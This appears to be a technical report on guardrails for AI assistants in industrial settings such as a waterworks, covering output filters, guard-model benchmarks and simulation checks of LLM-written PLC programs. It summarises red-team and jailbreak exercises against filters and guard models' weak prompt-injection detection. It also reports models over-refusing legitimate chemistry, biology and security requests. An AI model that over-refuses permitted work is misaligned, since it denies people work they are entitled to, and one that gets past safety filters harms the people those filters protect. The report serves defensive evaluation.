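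The remaining method is to give a general LLM the rule and the text and ask whether the text breaks the rule. This needs no training, and an engineer can change the rule by rewriting a paragraph. But it can be expensive, because a large model has to process all the text. Sharma and colleagues tried three versions of this method, and their smaller trained classifiers stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run.

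Any filter that gives a score also needs a threshold. For example, an answer about storing chlorine that scores 0.4 would pass at a threshold of 0.5 but be blocked at 0.3. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports how many bad outputs a guard model caught at different thresholds. On average, it caught 33.7% with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 38.8% at 1%, and 44.1% at 2%. Quadrupling the false-alarm rate raised the share caught by only about ten percentage points, and the guard model still missed more than half of the bad outputs. The test was hard, with failures unlike those the guard model had trained on.

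Buyers of a commercial filter may not be able to examine this trade-off. According to *Poly-Guard* (2025), many filter services, including ones from Microsoft and Amazon, return a verdict without a score. François and colleagues also criticize closed services for this, because some standard measures of a filter's quality need the score.

### When most flags are wrong

Harmful outputs are usually rare, so even a filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% can flag more harmless outputs than harmful ones. Suppose the assistant at the works produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are harmful, and the filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.5 harmful outputs and 99.9 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten of its roughly 109 flags are correct.

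In general, if a share *p* of outputs is harmful, the filter catches a share *r* of those, and its false-alarm rate is *f*, then the share of flags that are correct is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table keeps *p* at 0.1% and *r* at 95% and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False flags per 10,000 outputs | All flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9 | 109.4 | 9% |
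| 0.1% | 10.0 | 19.5 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 5.0 | 14.5 | 66% |

If one output in 10,000 were harmful and a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless outputs, fewer than one in a hundred flagged outputs would be harmful.

Small differences in a test have large effects for the same reason. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a guard model's results on 945 answers, of which 6.5% were harmful. The model gave fifteen more false alarms and one more miss with one test program than with another, and the share of its flags that were correct fell from 69% to 57%. In a test set where half the examples are harmful, as in many, that share would hardly have changed.

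### Anthropic's filters under attack

The best-documented tests concern filters that keep weapons knowledge from users. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against such misuse, judges filters by their security, their delay and memory use, and how useful the model remains. Anthropic's two main studies cover most of these criteria, although the company was testing its own product.

In the first study, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The attackers had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the prototype to answer them. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports that the attackers submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail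 that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

One report at first seemed to succeed because a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the filter had correctly flagged the answers. A test of the filter alone would have missed this fault.

The researchers then built a more practical version of the filter for chemical weapons and tested it with prepared attacks, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from its training. The protected model blocked more than 95% of such attacks, compared with 14% for the same model with safety training alone. The filter raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These figures are much better for a buyer, but this version was not tested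 through thousands of hours of human attacks.

The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), checks each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer can look harmless by itself. It also reduces computation by filtering in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model has already calculated while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. The researchers estimate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

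The researchers compared four systems. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got at least half as much detail as it would have without protection, on more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious breaches | Computing cost, oldest system = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
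| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost and the low refusal rate are both easy to believe. The refusal rate was measured over a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the filter scoring requests in the background. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the false-alarm rate was probably no higher than 0.05%.

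The gain in security is less certain. The newest system had one breach in 198,000 attempts. If it were no better than the oldest, that many attempts would lead to 3.7 breaches on average, but to one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, though many are small variations by the same person. That repetition also means one breach in 198,000 attempts is not a miss rate. The closest figure to a miss rate comes from a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded attacks, of which about 1.4% succeeded against the best probe working alone, at a false-alarm setting of 0.1%.

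Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding one method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Attackers in the earlier paid programme had found no such method against the two-stage system without a probe either. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside that programme later found some such methods, using automated tools and substantial effort.

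### Guard models that anyone can run

A plant that hosts its own model has to supply its own filter, often a free guard model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, most of them from public collections and 145 of them new. The models are fairly small, with one to nine billion parameters, and Young ran them on a single type of data-centre graphics card.

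| Guard model | Harmless prompts passed | Harmful prompts blocked | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 91.8% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 88.0% | 77.1% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 65.7% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.3% | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

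The model that did best on public prompts did worse on the new ones than most of the others shown here. Young suspects that the model's training data included the public prompts, or very similar ones, but says the study cannot prove this.

I would also be careful with the results on the new prompts. Young wrote them for the study and expected them to be hard to catch, and with only 145 prompts the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Some labels are debatable. One example prompt asks which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking staff into giving away access), which a plant's security officer could also ask. The prompt counts listed for each source add up to 1,545, a hundred more than the stated total. These problems can't entirely explain Qwen3Guard's large drop, but I would not rank the guard models by the last column.

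Two of the ten models sometimes answered the harmful prompt instead of judging it, in 13.6% of one model's responses and 11.1% of the other's. A plant can guard against this with a format rule that treats any response other than "safe" as a block.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case of a detector, protectai-v2, that does well only on familiar material. It had a perfect F1 score, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, on a test set that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts published after its release, it scored zero, meaning it caught none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation, though the second set may also contain a kind of request that the detector was never meant to catch. Those 200 prompts come from JailbreakBench, which Young had already counted among the public collections, so other filters may have seen them in training.

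Llama Guard 4 has since replaced Llama Guard 3. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tested the newer model with a generous false-alarm limit of 10%. It caught 83% of cases in which a harmful task had been split into parts, and 89% when it was given the benchmark's own list of rules. It caught only 49% of prompt injections without the list and 52% with it. Qwen3Guard caught 69% of the split tasks and 24% of the prompt injections. A filter for an agent that reads maintenance notes should be judged on its prompt injection result, not its average.

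### Wrong pipes and refused chemistry

All these filters look for categories such as weapons, abuse or hacking. Sharma and colleagues note that they did not train their chemical weapons classifiers to catch other harms, such as planning a bank robbery. An engineering error such as a wrong pipe thickness is even further from what these classifiers learned to recognise.

Suppose an engineer at the works asks how thick the wall of a steel main must be. The main has a diameter of 600 mm and carries water at 2 megapascals (MPa), and the steel may bear a stress of 120 MPa. The usual formula for a thin pipe divides pressure times diameter by twice the permitted stress:

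2 × 600 / (2 × 120) = 5 mm

The assistant confuses the radius with the diameter and answers 2.5 mm, which would put the steel under twice the permitted stress. A guard model trained on weapons or abuse would have no basis for flagging this answer, and a format rule that accepts values from 2 to 20 mm would allow it. A rule that repeats the calculation from the engineer's own figures would catch the error, and an ordinary spreadsheet can do this.

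Some evidence from genetics suggests that specialized filters work better than general LLMs. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screen for genome designs and compares it with general LLMs on 100 dangerous designs and 100 harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the screen caught 63% of the dangerous designs and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 1%. The developers ran this test themselves, and some of the other LLMs refused to assess many of the designs, so the comparison with those models is harder to interpret. I still expect the same pattern for pipes and pressure vessels, where the rules are older and clearer than in genetics.

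General filters can also refuse legitimate engineering questions. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical weapons filter wrongly blocked 1.5% of questions from a standard chemistry test but 26.05% from a much harder one. On 1,000 chemistry-related chats, it blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. This increase in refusals was roughly nine times the increase in ordinary traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes. A chemist at a waterworks is likely to ask questions closer to those on the harder test than to ordinary traffic.

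Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much broader filters. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that it refused between 12.4% and 20.0% of the questions in three sets of medical text questions, and 99.4% in a fourth set about rare diseases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of any set. Difficulty does not explain the refusals, because in one set all three other models had correctly answered most of the questions that Fable 5 failed to get right. Fable 5 also refused one of three cases of the same inherited disease and answered the other two. The service marked the refusals as blocks and usually returned no text, which suggests a filter, but Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish what triggered it.

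Those figures are already out of date. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August but still bars work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

Security work has a similar problem, because defenders and attackers use the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from student teams defending computers in a competition. Three LLMs refused 12.2% of them overall and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attack. The models refused more often when requests mentioned the user's authority to do the work, and rewording those requests to omit it lowered the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, and the refusals came from their safety training rather than a separate filter.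 The refusal count also includes vague answers. Even so, an engineer who wants to secure a PLC has to ask similar questions. The study's list of suspicious words includes "payload", "shell" and "bypass", which a mechanical engineer might use for a crane, a heat exchanger and a pipe around a valve.

Separate filters seem to have the same weakness. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 laboratory tasks, the suppliers' filters caused most refusals in the majority of systems tested. When the testers asked plainly, the systems refused legitimate research more often than the threats the testers had constructed. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gives a smaller example from programming, a request for Rust code with "unsafe" types. "Unsafe" is a normal term in Rust and has nothing to do with hacking.

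Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose replacing bans on whole topics with an assessment of each request. They weigh what the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow and how technically complex the request is against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask such things. A question about closing unused ports on a PLC would do well on the last two factors. The framework seems sensible to me, but somebody has to estimate all five factors, and a supplier knows little about how often water engineers ask about ports.

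### Why a plant needs its own test

Published results are based on other people's requests. The works' staff routinely ask about chlorine, shutdowns and defeated trips, and a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% on public traffic may do far worse on those questions. The works can check this fairly easily by running last year's questions through the filter and counting the blocks. The lower the false-alarm rate it wants to establish, the more questions it needs.

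Updates can also make a test result obsolete. A probe reads numbers from inside one model, so each new version needs a new probe, or at least a new test. A supplier can also alter a filter without the plant deciding to, as the August change to Fable 5 shows. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's comparison of its own product with a rival's, acknowledges that its result applies only to the version of the rival product that earlier studies had measured.

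A filter may change which model answers. Anthropic's help page describes a setting that passes a flagged message to another model, and users can turn it off so that the conversation pauses instead. A plant that has tested Fable 5 on relief valves has not tested the weaker model that might answer a flagged question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its filters refused some test prompts or sent them to a weaker model. For routine work, Anthropic's help page says that, as of September 2026, false alarms were rarest in biology and two categories related to AI development, which suggests a higher rate for cybersecurity, which matters more to a plant.

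A fixed set of attacks also cannot measure how well a filter holds up against an attacker who studies it and tries again. Tests by people paid to attack the filter come closer, but they end when the money or time runs out.

### The case for an imperfect filter

Defenders of filters reply that every barrier takes an attacker effort to get past, even one that sometimes fails. Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence for this. In the oldest of their four systems, attackers needed 27 hours on average to find a method that worked on all the target questions. In the system that reads requests and answers together, they found only one such method, and it took 100 hours. Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. One model's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one kind of attack and to 49% under another.

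Small losses add up when a task has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that an unprotected model gets a non-expert through each step of a weapons process with a probability of 95%. They take their most successful attacker's results as a cautious guide and assume that the filter leaves a 60% chance of full help and a 40% chance of partial help, which works only half the time. The probability per step is then

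0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over ten steps, the chance of success falls from about 60% to about 7%. The researchers stress that this is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and people can ask again after a failure.

The argument is good for weapons but weaker for a waterworks, where an intruder may need only one answer, such as the default password for a gateway.

The low price is a better reason to add a filter. If the oldest of the four systems cost about as much to run as the filter in the first study, the newest would add less than 1% to the cost of the model. The main drawback is likely to be false alarms. During the summer, Fable 5 showed users a warning that its safeguards "may flag safe, routine coding, cybersecurity or biology work", according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*. A plant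 that buys a model as a service will usually get the supplier's filter with it, and can put its effort into rules that check units and repeat calculations.

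## Simulation tests of AI-written control programs and designs

Besides checking the text of a PLC program with a filter, engineers can run the program before it controls a real pump. They can connect it to a simulated tank, for example, and see whether the tank overflows. The test becomes a guardrail when the plant refuses to install any program that fails it.

### Five checks on a control program

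Suppose the assistant at the water works has written a program to fill the tank. Engineers generally start with the checks that need the fewest resources. Each check below can find mistakes that the earlier ones miss.

| Check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The program uses a timer that this make of PLC does not have | The program stops the pump at the wrong level |
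| Static rules, applied to the program's text | Nothing in the program ever sets the output that closes the inlet valve | The program closes the valve, but too late |
| Model checking against a stated property | A rare combination of readings starts the pump against a closed outlet | The property itself is wrong |
| Simulation with a modelled plant | The program waits 30 seconds for a valve that can take 40 | Rain enters through a hatch that the model leaves out |
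| A test on the real controller hardware | Signals reach the real PLC later than the program expects | A worn valve on site behaves differently from the one on the test bench |

Compilation turns the program's text into instructions that a controller can run. Many AI-written programs fail to compile because each manufacturer has its own version of Structured Text, the PLC language that most resembles ordinary code. Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, had several models write 100 programs each for Mitsubishi Electric controllers. GPT-5's programs compiled in 56% of cases when the model relied on general knowledge, and in 87% when software first retrieved material such as passages from the manufacturer's manuals. *AutoPLC* (2024) reports a compilation rate above 90% with similar help. Without that help, Claude 3.5's programs compiled in 27% of cases on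 Siemens's software and 58% on CODESYS, another widely used system.

Static rules are used to check a program's code without running it. When Kersting and colleagues prepared training examples, they rejected any program that declared a function block (a reusable component such as a timer) but never called it. Such a program can compile and still have an alarm timer that never starts.

A model checker needs a stated property to test, such as "the drain valve never opens during dosing". *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) connected an LLM to a compiler and a model checker, which returned errors so that the LLM could try again, and an engineer could also step in. The success rate rose from 47% to 72% with models such as GPT-4 and Code Llama, which are now mainly of historical interest.

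According to *PLCWorld*, LLM4PLC's model checker examines a model of the plan, which the LLM also writes, so the plan can pass while the finished program contains a mistake. In *Agents4PLC*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) checked the program itself instead. With GPT-4o, their system produced verifiable programs for 68% of 16 easy tasks and 42.3% of seven medium ones, according to *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026). *AutoPLC* reports 78% across all 23 tasks.

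Passing formal verification can guarantee less than it seems to. For *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), PLC engineers audited a later version of the same benchmark, with 117 tasks. After the audit, 53 tasks were revised because of problems such as wrong constants, contradictions and properties that were always true, which any program would satisfy. The benchmark also counts a program as verified if it satisfies at least 80% of a task's properties, so a program can violate one property out of five, such as a requirement that a pump stop, and still pass.

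Tu and colleagues ran their model checker on 32 programs that used a common type of timer, and it reached no verdict on any of their 174 properties, mostly because the tools could not translate the programs or did not support their patterns. For programs without timers, it reached a verdict on at least three quarters of the properties. Control programs often need timers, so a plant that relies on model checking should count how often the checker reaches no verdict.

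### Running a program against a plant

The simplest test feeds a program recorded sensor readings and compares its commands with the recorded ones. *Trace2ST* (2026) uses this test on programs that an LLM has reconstructed from recordings of a controller's inputs and outputs. Most of the remaining errors were in branches that the recordings never exercised. After the researchers added a recording aimed at those branches, agreement on unseen, deliberately difficult inputs rose from 0.80 to 0.98. Similarly, a year of ordinary readings from the water works may include no case of a stuck level sensor, so a program that doesn't handle one would pass.

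Recorded readings also don't change in response to the program's commands. If the program leaves the inlet open, the recording still shows the tank's level at the time it was recorded. A closed-loop simulation calculates a new level from each command and feeds it back to the program as the next reading. *PLCWorld* does this on every scan, which is one pass through the PLC's cycle.

The benchmark has 100 tasks, half about moving machinery and half about handling parts. The researchers drew on 2,201 project files and related documents from industry, but invented new layouts and numbers for every task. An easy task involves one basic function, such as gripping a part. A medium task links several functions within one job, and a hard task has independent jobs that share equipment or space. In one hard task, the program must coordinate assembly, inspection, rework and removal on a single rotating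 table.

Each model receives a description of the equipment and the range of conditions it must handle. The model then writes one program, which the simulator runs under several specific conditions that differ in starting positions, response times or requests. This gives 473 pairs of task and condition. The model has no tools and gets no feedback or second attempt.

The tests score task success and safety violations separately. A program succeeds if the plant reaches the required state by the deadline, in the right order, and stays there as long as the task requires. It commits a safety violation if it breaks any stated constraint during the run, for example by running equipment while an interlock forbids it. A program can therefore complete the task and still commit a violation, or fail without committing one, for example by doing nothing.

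### The gripper that lifts too soon

In one of the benchmark's examples, a gripper must hold a part before a lift raises it. The AI-written program commands the gripper to close, waits a fixed time and starts the lift. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift rises without the part.

In a related task in the benchmark, the gripper's specified closing time is 0.10 to 0.20 seconds and a scan runs every 0.01 seconds. If the program waits 15 scans, or 0.15 seconds, before lifting, a gripper that closes in 0.12 seconds will hold the part firmly in time. A gripper that takes 0.19 seconds is also within specification, but the lift will start 0.04 seconds before it has closed.

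This program would compile and would satisfy the property "the lift never starts before the command to close", because the commands come in that order. A simulation with a single closing time of 0.12 seconds would not reveal the error either. The error appears only when the test varies the closing time across the permitted range.

The program should wait until the sensor detects a held part, and raise an alarm if this does not happen within, say, half a second. A longer fixed wait would also work for every gripper within the specification, but it would fail if the gripper slowed with wear or if there were no part to grip.

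### Easy jobs, shared equipment and the execution gap

Each of the six models wrote three programs for every task, which made 1,419 cases per model. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, 84.09% of medium ones and 24.51% of hard ones.

Before the simulation, a common upstream check read each program. It confirmed that the program had the required structure, declared its inputs and outputs correctly, never wrote to an input and used only supported language features. The *execution gap* is the share of cases that pass this check and then fail the task, break a safety constraint or do both:

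execution gap = (accepted cases with a failure or a violation) / (all accepted cases)

For GPT-5.5, 1,393 cases passed the check. In 289 of them, the program failed the task without an observed constraint violation. In another 215 it failed and broke a constraint, and in 16 it succeeded but broke a constraint. The gap is 520 / 1,393, or 37.33%.

The table combines the two kinds of task. Its last column gives the share of all 1,419 cases that succeeded without an observed violation. The total includes cases that the upstream check rejected.

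| Model | Success, easy cases | Success, hard cases | Passed upstream check | Execution gap | Success without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 24.5% | 98.2% | 37.3% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5% | 13.7% | 82.5% | 30.7% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9% | 19.2% | 72.4% | 33.2% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1% | 3.1% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5% | 1.2% | 65.1% | 46.9% | 34.6% |
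| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0.0% | 15.4% | 87.7% | 1.9% |

GPT-5.5 produced more safe successes overall than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the upstream check rejected many more of Gemini's programs. A buyer who compared only the gaps would still choose Gemini. The gap measures how far to trust a program that has passed the check, so it is more useful for judging the check than for judging the model.

In the hard machinery tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety constraint in 65% of the cases that ran, compared with under 2% in the easy ones. Shared equipment may not be the only reason, since the hard tasks also had an average of 128 input and output signals, compared with nine in the easy ones. The researchers caution that their results do not isolate the effect of shared equipment.

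Few of the failures happened because programs were slow. In about 73% of the bad outcomes across all models and workflows, the program did not produce a valid completion by the deadline. When the researchers reran the same programs with twice as much time to finish, fewer than 2% of these cases became successes. Most of the programs were apparently stuck or had gone wrong in some other way.

The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Overall success rose from 2% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 63% for the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. The absolute scores will probably be outdated soon, but testing in a simulator will remain useful for longer, because even a much better model can write a program that waits 0.15 seconds for a gripper that needs 0.19.

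### Extra checks without better programs

The researchers adapted four workflows that check and repair their own programs (LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC) to the benchmark and ran each with GPT-5.5. They compared the failures with those from a single matched run in which GPT-5.5 simply wrote the programs.

| Method, all with GPT-5.5 | Execution gap | Task success | Cases with a safety violation | Typical tokens per task |
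|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing (matched baseline) | 39.22% | 61.10% | 88 | 12,000 |
| AutoPLC | 40.69% | 63.00% | 73 | 31,000 |
| LLM4PLC | 44.35% | 57.93% | 91 | 48,000 |
| SemaPLC | 45.53% | 55.39% | 90 | 524,000 |
| Agents4PLC | 48.84% | 52.85% | 85 | 73,000 |

None of the workflows had a smaller gap than the baseline. The differences in task success could be due to chance, since every 95% confidence interval against the matched run includes zero. AutoPLC had the fewest safety violations, but it was not better on every group of tasks, and each workflow had only one run. The token figures are medians from a separate set of 18 tasks.

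One likely reason for the disappointing results is that checking seldom led to a repair. In the 18-task set, LLM4PLC revised its first program in five tasks and AutoPLC in two. The model checker also often returned no verdict, which left the LLM with nothing to correct. It had a limit of 120 seconds and timed out on 69 of the 100 tasks under Agents4PLC and on 63 under LLM4PLC, with tool errors on another 23.

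Agents4PLC's model checker finished and verified the properties in 11 tasks. The programs for those tasks succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and never broke a safety constraint. These may have been the simpler tasks, so the figures do not prove that verification made the programs better. They do suggest treating "verified" and "timed out" as very different results, even though both workflows submitted a program either way.

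The comparison is also somewhat unfair to these workflows. The researchers left out LLM4PLC's human feedback, rebuilt Agents4PLC from its published description because the released code was incomplete, and omitted a part of AutoPLC that needs correct example programs. An engineer who answered LLM4PLC's questions might have helped fix some of its programs.

### A mistake in both the program and its test

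The three failures among those 40 verified cases match a single program, which the researchers examined closely. The program controls a gripper that must release a part onto a receiver. The input X22 becomes true when the receiver has the part. The LLM treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready for the part, and wrote a program that opens the gripper only if X22 is true.

Agents4PLC also had the LLM derive properties from the task description without showing it the program. The LLM repeated the mistake, and one property prohibited the gripper from opening before completion unless X22 was true. The program satisfied this property, so it passed the model checker.

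In the simulated plant, X22 starts false and can become true only after the gripper opens. The program doesn't open the gripper until X22 is true, so the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under all three conditions.

The model checker could not have detected this because it had no model of the plant and so allowed X22 to take any value at any time. Even if somebody had added the property "the gripper can open at some point", the checker could have satisfied it by setting X22 to true, which the real receiver would never do while the gripper was closed.

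This is a common-cause failure, and generating the properties separately did not prevent it. A similar mistake at the water works would be a program that starts the pump only when the flow switch detects moving water, so the pump would never start. The same LLM might well write a property that requires this behaviour, whereas an engineer who knows the pump would see that the flow comes after the start. A simulation can provide a similarly independent check, provided that somebody other than the LLM decides how the simulated plant behaves.

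The stuck gripper broke no safety constraint, and a factory might lose only an hour of production from it. But a pump that never starts can leave a town without water, so the waterworks should treat task failure as a safety matter whenever people depend on the task.

### What the simulator leaves out

The researchers tested the benchmark itself fairly thoroughly. Correct reference programs succeeded without a violation in all 473 cases, and so did 72 alternative programs in the 378 cases tested. The researchers also wrote 542 programs with deliberate faults, and the simulator detected the intended fault in every one under at least one condition. Four practitioners reviewed the task descriptions, which led to 18 revisions.

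These tests show that the simulator applies its own rules consistently, but not that it behaves like real equipment, because nobody has compared its responses with measurements from physical machines. It models how long a gripper takes to close, but not contact forces or the bending of parts. A program could therefore succeed in the simulation even if it would crush a fragile part or lift a heavy one with a weak grip. The tasks are synthetic, and the industrial documents behind them are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how typical the tasks are.

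Another limit is that the upstream check used neither an external compiler nor formal verification, so the execution gap does not measure how many faulty programs would pass those checks. Adding a compiler would probably not have eliminated the gap. Among final programs that compiled, 208 of 469 cases for LLM4PLC and 179 of 452 for AutoPLC still ended in a failure or a violation.

The researchers did not use a compiler as the common check because the open-source compiler they tried, with their settings, rejected 31 of the 100 correct reference programs over how they converted or mixed number types. A plant that used it to screen programs would have had the same rate of false alarms.

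Real controllers can also run the same program differently from simulated ones. *PLCWorld* ran 1,205 AI-written programs on its own software and on an independent implementation, using 5,570 cases in total. The detailed records differed in 18 cases. Thirteen involved conversions between seconds and milliseconds, and five involved numbers too large for their memory location, which one implementation treated as an error and the other wrapped round. A 16-bit counter that wraps round goes from 32,767 to −32,768, which could be serious if it measures how many litres of chlorine solution a pump has added. None of the differences changed a verdict, but a plant would still want to test the program on its own model of PLC. Fakih and colleagues moved towards this by testing programs on a small physical model of a factory.

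### SemaPLC's gate and its use at KUKA

An AI assistant might write a program that passes every test, then make a small change to one starting value and deliver a version that nobody has run. Tu and colleagues designed SemaPLC to prevent this with what they call a verification gate.

The AI agent writes a program and reviews it against the requirements with a checklist. The software then compiles the program, loads a copy into a running PLC environment, forces chosen inputs and records the outputs. A gate accepts a pass only if the tool's own log records it. Even an edit that looks trivial cancels all earlier passes. When a check fails, the agent can make at most two repairs for that check. If the program still does not pass, the software reports the task as incomplete. At delivery, the gate also checks that the file is identical to the last version that compiled.

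In one refinery task, the program was supposed to change a setpoint to 500 if flow was low and to 2,500 if a transmitter was faulty. The agent's draft compiled but used 2,500 for both, and the error appeared when the software forced low flow. The agent corrected the line, and the software repeated the checks.

Tu and colleagues measured what each check added, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly small model, on 65 tasks from existing industrial plant descriptions. They scored each program by the share of its outputs that matched those of a correct program. The average score was 23.1 out of 100 with no checks, 30.3 with the checklist, 43.7 after adding compilation, and 54.1 after adding the runtime test. Part of the gain, including the gain from the runtime test, came from programs that would otherwise not have run. The runtime test hardly changed the compilation rate, but the share of outcomes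 lost because a program did not build or run fell from 19.7% to 3.3%. The results do not show how much of the test's 10.4-point gain came from programs that began to run and how much from programs that behaved better.

The same tests show that a program's text is not a reliable guide to how well it runs. Of the three older workflows, LLM4PLC scored highest on static rules but lowest when the programs were run. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC scored lowest on static rules but highest when its programs were run.

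With all the checks on, 24.4% of outcomes were still wrong values. Most of these, 17.3 percentage points, came from abnormal conditions, in tests that pushed a reading past its limit. The scores also left out outputs whose names suggested an alarm or a fault. A program could therefore be missing its high-level alarm without scoring lower, which makes the scores a poor guide to safety.

SemaPLC's advantage was much smaller with a strong model. Averaged over seven models, it scored 52.2 on the industrial tasks, against 31.4 for the best of the older workflows. With GPT-5.5, the scores were 65.4 and 63.6. *PLCWorld* used only GPT-5.5 and found no clear benefit, which fits this pattern. But in another of Tu and colleagues' tests, SemaPLC raised GPT-5.5's verified-pass rate on isolated programs from 71.8% to 82.1%. The evaluations also differed, since Tu and colleagues compared outputs with a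 reference program and *PLCWorld* followed the parts through a simulated plant.

KUKA, the robot manufacturer, has built a version of SemaPLC into its engineering software, and its developers run DeepSeek models on the company's own computers to keep project files private. Several internal projects reported an average saving of 45% in PLC development time. Many of the study's authors work for Midea or KUKA, and they do not explain how the projects measured the saving or give figures for faults found on site or after installation. The saving is a reason for companies to adopt such tools, but it does not show whether the programs are safer. KUKA's engineers still test and commission each program for the specific plant before it goes into operation.

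### Checking a design with arithmetic

Designs for things like beams contain no program to run, so they need other checks. Software can check the units, compare values with a permitted range, repeat the calculation with a solver and apply the rules of a design code. Suppose the water works asks its assistant to design a steel beam that spans 4 m and carries a hoist. The hoist lifts a pump that weighs 20 kilonewtons (kN) from the middle of the beam, and the permitted stress in the steel is 160 MPa.

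The stress is the bending moment divided by the section modulus, a measure of how well the beam's cross-section resists bending. The assistant calculates the moment as load × span / 8, which would be right if the load were spread evenly along the beam. It gets 10 kN·m, chooses a beam with a section modulus of 75 cm³ and reports a stress of 133 MPa.

The answer passes a unit check because a moment in newton-metres divided by a volume in cubic metres gives a pressure. The check would have caught the assistant leaving out the span, but it cannot detect a wrong pure number such as the 8. The answer also passes a range check that accepts stresses up to 160 MPa.

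A solver that knows where the load hangs uses load × span / 4 instead:

20 × 4 / 4 = 20 kN·m

The stress is then 267 MPa, far above the limit. If the assistant doubles the section modulus to 150 cm³, the stress falls to 133 MPa and the beam passes. But suppose the works also limits the beam's sag to one five-hundredth of its span, or 8 mm. For a typical beam of this size, the solver gives about 9.8 mm, so the design is strong enough but sags too much.

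Published tests of this kind of gate seem harder to find for designs than for PLC programs. *PLCWorld* lists two related projects. BuildArena tests whether LLMs can construct things under physical constraints, and MCCoder uses simulation to verify AI-written motion-control programs.

Other benchmarks test whether an LLM can do the checking itself. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (Anjum, Arshad and colleagues, 2025) describes DesignQA, which has 1,449 questions based on the rules of a student racing-car competition and one team's drawings. The models had to find rules, recognise components and judge whether a design complied. GPT-4o generally did best, but all the models struggled to find rules reliably and read engineering drawings. Anjum and colleagues also describe FDM-Bench, in which models looked for faults in the instructions for a 3D printer,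 and conclude that the models still needed improvement.

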